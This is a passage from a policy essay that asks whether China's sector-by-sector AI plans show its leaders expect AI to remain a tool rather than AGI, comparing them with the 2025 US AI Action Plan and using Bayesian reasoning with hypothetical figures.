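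Following the leader can be part of the hedge. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from American work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) and security. Following saves money if AGI is far away, and may be only a small disadvantage if AGI is near, provided a follower can still catch up.

Waiting would fail if the first country to build superintelligence could immediately disable its rivals' defences, as the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has warned. Sheehan doubts this, and said nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept. Chinese leaders may share his doubts, which would make waiting reasonable even if they expect AGI. They may also have no better option while they have fewer advanced chips.

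## How much a plan can reveal about what its authors expect

Leaders who are waiting for others to build AGI might publish the same plans as leaders who never expect it. The case for reading the tool view into China's plans is a short argument:

- The plans treat AI as an input to each sector.
- Leaders who expected transformative AGI would have written them differently.
- So China's leaders expect a tool.

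The plans support the opening premise well, with small exceptions such as the Outline's clause on general AI. The claim about what leaders who expect AGI would write is much less well supported. Checking it requires a comparison with a plan by someone who does expect AGI, because a closer reading of Chinese documents can't test it.

### An American plan without AGI

The United States published such a plan in July 2025, a month before the AI+ Opinion. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) opens with President Trump describing AI as one of several "transformative technologies" that could reshape the global balance of power. The State Council's Opinion also opens grandly, with a promise to reshape how humanity produces and lives, but both are practical documents.

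Much of the US plan is about adoption. Three of the 30 headings in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, are about getting firms, civilian agencies and the armed forces to use AI. The White House argues that the bottleneck is "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations and in sectors such as healthcare, and not necessarily a lack of models. Its remedies resemble China's. It wants centres where companies can test AI tools and share the results, national standards for fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, measurements of how much AI raises productivity in realistic tasks, and rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. The plan names a lead agency for most of its actions, as the Internet+ opinion did.

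The White House's AI Action Plan also left out AGI, and commentators noticed at once. The Center Square's opinion article *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomed the omission, arguing that the term has no clear definition and does not help guide policy. AEI, a Washington think tank, called the plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence, and worried that this left the country exposed to machines that could outthink their creators. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* also noted the omission and was generally positive about the rest of the plan.

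The term "AGI" was familiar in Washington. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, wrote in its advice on the plan that AI was advancing quickly towards AGI. Dean Ball, the plan's main staff writer, has worked at the foundation since leaving the White House. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". He thought general superintelligence would probably arrive in five to ten years, or a little later.

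Ball expected superintelligence but still wrote a plan about adoption, permits and retraining. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that for each objective he looked for two to six actions that agencies could take immediately with their existing legal powers and money. A forecast of superintelligence would not have given those agencies anything to do. While drafting, he said, he would ask an AI model to list every statutory power available. He then sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, which led to between 20 and 40 separate negotiations.

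The plan also has no section on agriculture, although Ball wanted one. He believed that AI could soon automate large parts of farming, but he did not have enough proposals he was confident in. A reader who inferred from the omission that he expected little from AI in farming would have been wrong.

Ball's forecast even gave him a reason to focus on adoption. He doubts that superintelligence could take over the world overnight, because organisations replace their equipment slowly. Some American nuclear submarines will serve until the 2050s, and he thinks connecting the military's systems to a common software platform could take 15 to 20 years or more. Someone who expects very capable AI soon but slow adoption might well decide that government should work on adoption.

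This example involves only one drafter, and his forecast was not the president's. According to Ball, Trump wanted the plan to secure American dominance in AI, which doesn't require any particular view of AGI. The American case therefore shows that someone who expects superintelligence can write such a plan, but not how often a whole leadership that expected it would approve one.

The American plan also has passages with no close equivalent in the AI+ Opinion. It calls for intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, and for government experts to test whether the strongest models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It proposes a military research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also calls for data centres that can resist attacks by the most capable states, partly because future AI could have "vastly expanded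 capabilities". The AI+ Opinion calls for a system to assess what models can do, but does not mention foreign laboratories or weapons.

A government that took AGI seriously would have more reason to want these measures, though one that didn't might still want them all, since ordinary models can already help hackers. Their absence from AI+ is therefore better evidence than the sector-by-sector layout or the missing word "AGI" that leaders expect a tool. This evidence is still imperfect, because Beijing could give such tasks to the security ministry or the army in documents it never publishes.

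### The habit of planning by sector

The simplest rival explanation for the layout is that China's government plans this way for any technology. The Internet+ opinion of 2015 has the same structure, and nobody expected the Internet to match human ability. In DigiChina's translation, even the supporting measures list the responsible agencies in brackets, with the intellectual property office leading on patents and the quality inspection agency on standards. The State Council also wrote that the Internet had "limitless potential" when combined with other fields, so that plan too combined large hopes with a sector-by-sector layout.

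Officials used the method again a year later in a plan for AI itself, which covered smart homes, self-driving cars, security, wearables and robotics (*"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, 2016, translated by CSET). *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces the underlying idea to Deng Xiaoping, who took power in 1978 and made science and technology the driver of agriculture, industry and defence, the other three of his Four Modernizations. Deng regarded technology as a "productive force" in its own right. AI+ applies the same idea to AI and uses the same vocabulary.

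These precedents show that leaders who expect a tool write sector-by-sector plans, but leaders who expect AGI might write them too. If leaders give ministries this kind of plan for every new technology, its format is very weak evidence of what they expect from AI.

Some evidence weighs against this explanation. The State Council did not assign the AI+ Opinion's fields to particular ministries, so its drafters had more freedom than the 2015 drafters. They could have added a field for general AI without first finding a ministry to run it. The Recommendations came from the Party, not the ministries, yet they are just as practical about AI.

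The explanation would have more support if senior leaders treated AI differently in texts that don't have to assign tasks. The closest example of such a text is the Political Bureau's brief 2023 instruction on general AI. Stronger evidence would be a speech in which Xi told officials to prepare for AGI while the ministries kept writing plans for using AI in mines and clinics.

### Caution about dates

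Drafters may also avoid promises that the government could publicly fail to keep. Missing a goal of AGI by 2030 would embarrass the government. The 90 percent adoption target is safer because officials can still choose a way of measuring adoption that shows China meeting it.

American officials also preferred goals they could deliver. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) says that the plan "was not an exercise in vague future modelling" and consisted of near-term goals that the government could conceivably carry out. By 27 August 2026, agencies had publicly completed seven of its 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. They did best on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document, and worse on those that required it to build something or get companies and other governments to agree. Officials who expect an audit like this have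 good reason to leave AGI out of a plan, whatever they think of its prospects.

The best evidence that drafters were being cautious would be an earlier draft of the AI+ Opinion with goals for model ability that were later deleted. Criticism of officials for missing the dated technical goals of the 2017 plan would also support this explanation. If that experience made drafters careful, the lack of such dates in 2025 reflects bureaucratic risk more than expectations about AI.

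Caution can only partly explain the missing dates, because leaders who were sure that AGI would arrive by 2030 would risk little by promising it. The missing dates therefore still suggest that China's leaders are unsure about timing, though not that they rule AGI out.

### Secret aims

Public texts may leave out the most important things Chinese leaders expect from AI. Beijing has a clear motive to keep quiet about AGI, since openly declaring a race would strengthen the case in Washington for tighter chip controls. The White House has told US intelligence agencies to watch foreign frontier AI projects, so Chinese officials can assume that Americans will study anything they publish.

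Secrecy is common in open governments too. Ball circulated his draft in pieces partly to reduce the risk of a leak. The Wilson Center could not verify from public sources whether agencies had made progress on 33 of the 103 recommendations, and noted that some of the work might not be public.

Almost any public text is compatible with a secret aim, so reading more plans can neither confirm nor refute one. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as leaked instructions, very large purchases of chips or electricity with no commercial customer, or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Chan searched for such evidence in early 2026 and found no hidden race.

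*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) also looks beyond policy documents to energy, computing, chips and talent. It describes how the state plans wind and solar bases, nuclear stations and upgraded coal plants together with large data centre clusters. Such an expansion would help a secret AGI project, but it would also serve hospitals and factories that use ordinary AI. It would be stronger evidence of an AGI project if a large share of the computing power went to a single laboratory.

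The Outline's clause on general AI is also evidence against secrecy, since a government that wanted to hide any interest in AGI would have removed it. Beijing might still be hiding the scale of its effort, but there is no good evidence that it is.

### An economy that needs growth now

Weak household demand and a shrinking workforce give China's leaders pressing reasons to spread today's AI. Leaders who expected AGI in 2035 would still have to pay pensions and find workers for factories in 2027.

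The AI+ Opinion directly supports this explanation because it includes consumption as a field and calls for agents in jobs that are short of workers. Even before AI+ and Internet+, the government was trying to raise domestic demand through new information products and services, as the State Council's *Some Opinions Concerning Stimulating Information Consumption and Expanding Internal Demand* (2013) shows.

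If economic need shaped the plans, their emphasis should change with the economy. Officials would promote AI gadgets less when households were spending freely, and send most robots to the regions and trades with the fewest workers. They would also judge the programme by its effect on output. Arcesati suggests productivity per worker would measure success better than the number of robots deployed. Officials still mostly count projects, models and firms, although the Outline includes an indicator for labour productivity.

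This and the habit of planning by sector are the best-supported rival explanations. Neither is evidence that the leaders expect AGI, but under either one, leaders who expected AGI would write much the same plan as leaders who expected a tool.

### How far the plans should change a reader's mind

In a hypothetical example, the leaders of 100 governments expect AI to remain a tool, and the leaders of another 100 expect AGI. A reader who knows nothing else about one of these governments would put the probability that its leaders expect a tool at 50 percent.

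If 95 of the 100 tool-minded governments and 70 of the 100 AGI-minded ones would write a sector-by-sector plan like China's, 165 governments would have such a plan. Of those, 95, or about 58 percent, would expect a tool. Reading the plan would therefore raise the probability of the tool view by only eight percentage points, from 50 percent.

If only 20 of the AGI-minded governments would write such a plan, tool-minded governments make up 95 of the 115 that would, or about 83 percent. The plan and the behaviour of tool-minded governments are the same in both cases, so the result differs only because AGI-minded governments behave differently.

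The general formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. For both the tool view and the AGI view, we multiply the view's starting probability by the chance that leaders who hold it would write such a plan. We then divide the tool view's result by the sum of the two results to get its revised probability.

The starting probability also matters:

| Belief in the tool view before reading the plan | Afterwards, if 70% of AGI-minded leaders would write it | Afterwards, if 20% would |
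|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 54% |
| 50% | 58% | 83% |
| 80% | 84% | 95% |

Nobody can measure the true figure, because nobody has a sample of governments that expect AGI. Ball's plan and the economic pressures on Beijing both make 70 percent more plausible than 20. If the figure is 70 percent, two people who disagreed before reading the plans should still disagree almost as much afterwards.

The Outline's AI chapter and the sector plans largely derive from the AI+ Opinion, so it would also be a mistake to count each document as fresh evidence. Five independent plans, each as informative as the one in the 70 percent case, would raise belief in the tool view from 50 to about 82 percent, but another sector plan adds almost nothing to what the Opinion already showed about the leaders' expectations.

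The clause on general AI is evidence against the tool view. Suppose that, among leaders who write a sector-by-sector plan, 60 percent of those who expect AGI would include such a clause, compared with 40 percent of those who expect a tool. The probability of the tool view would then fall from 58 to 47.5 percent. These figures are also guesses, but they show that one mild clause could cancel the effect of the layout, because the layout is such weak evidence.

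### Belief, timing and the role of the state

"What leaders expect" can mean what they believe AI will eventually become, or when they think it will get there. A plan may show only what they think the state should do in the meantime. People who argue that leaders expect a tool infer this from the tasks set for the state, but leaders' beliefs can easily differ from what those tasks suggest.

Ball, for example, expects superintelligence, probably within about a decade, but wanted the federal government to remove obstacles and leave private companies to build it. Yu sums up China's approach with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Officials who follow it will plan power stations, data centres and school courses, and leave model development largely to companies such as DeepSeek. Their plans would contain little about AGI even if all these officials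 expected it.

Conversely, leaders who thought of AI as an ordinary tool might still put AI laboratories under state control because they feared what citizens or foreign spies could do with it. An American reader might mistake that for a race to AGI.

The plans are more informative about timing, because the Outline covers a fixed period that ends in 2030. Leaders who expected AGI before then would have good reason to doubt a five-year programme of retraining, pilot bases and industry standards, but those who expected it in the 2040s would not.

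The imaginary governments can show the difference. Keep the 100 tool-minded ones, but split the AGI-minded group into 50 that expect AGI by 2030 and 50 that expect it much later. Suppose that 30 percent of the early group and 90 percent of the late group would write a plan like China's. That gives 15 and 45 governments, alongside the 95 that expect a tool:

| What the leaders expect | Probability before reading the plan | Probability afterwards |
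|---|---|---|
| A tool | 50% | 61% |
| AGI well after 2030 | 25% | 29% |
| AGI by 2030 | 25% | 10% |

The plan makes it much less likely that China's leaders expect AGI soon, but slightly more likely that they expect it later. Given the plan, these numbers imply a 90% chance that the leaders do not expect AGI by 2030, but only a little over a 60% chance that they do not expect it at all.
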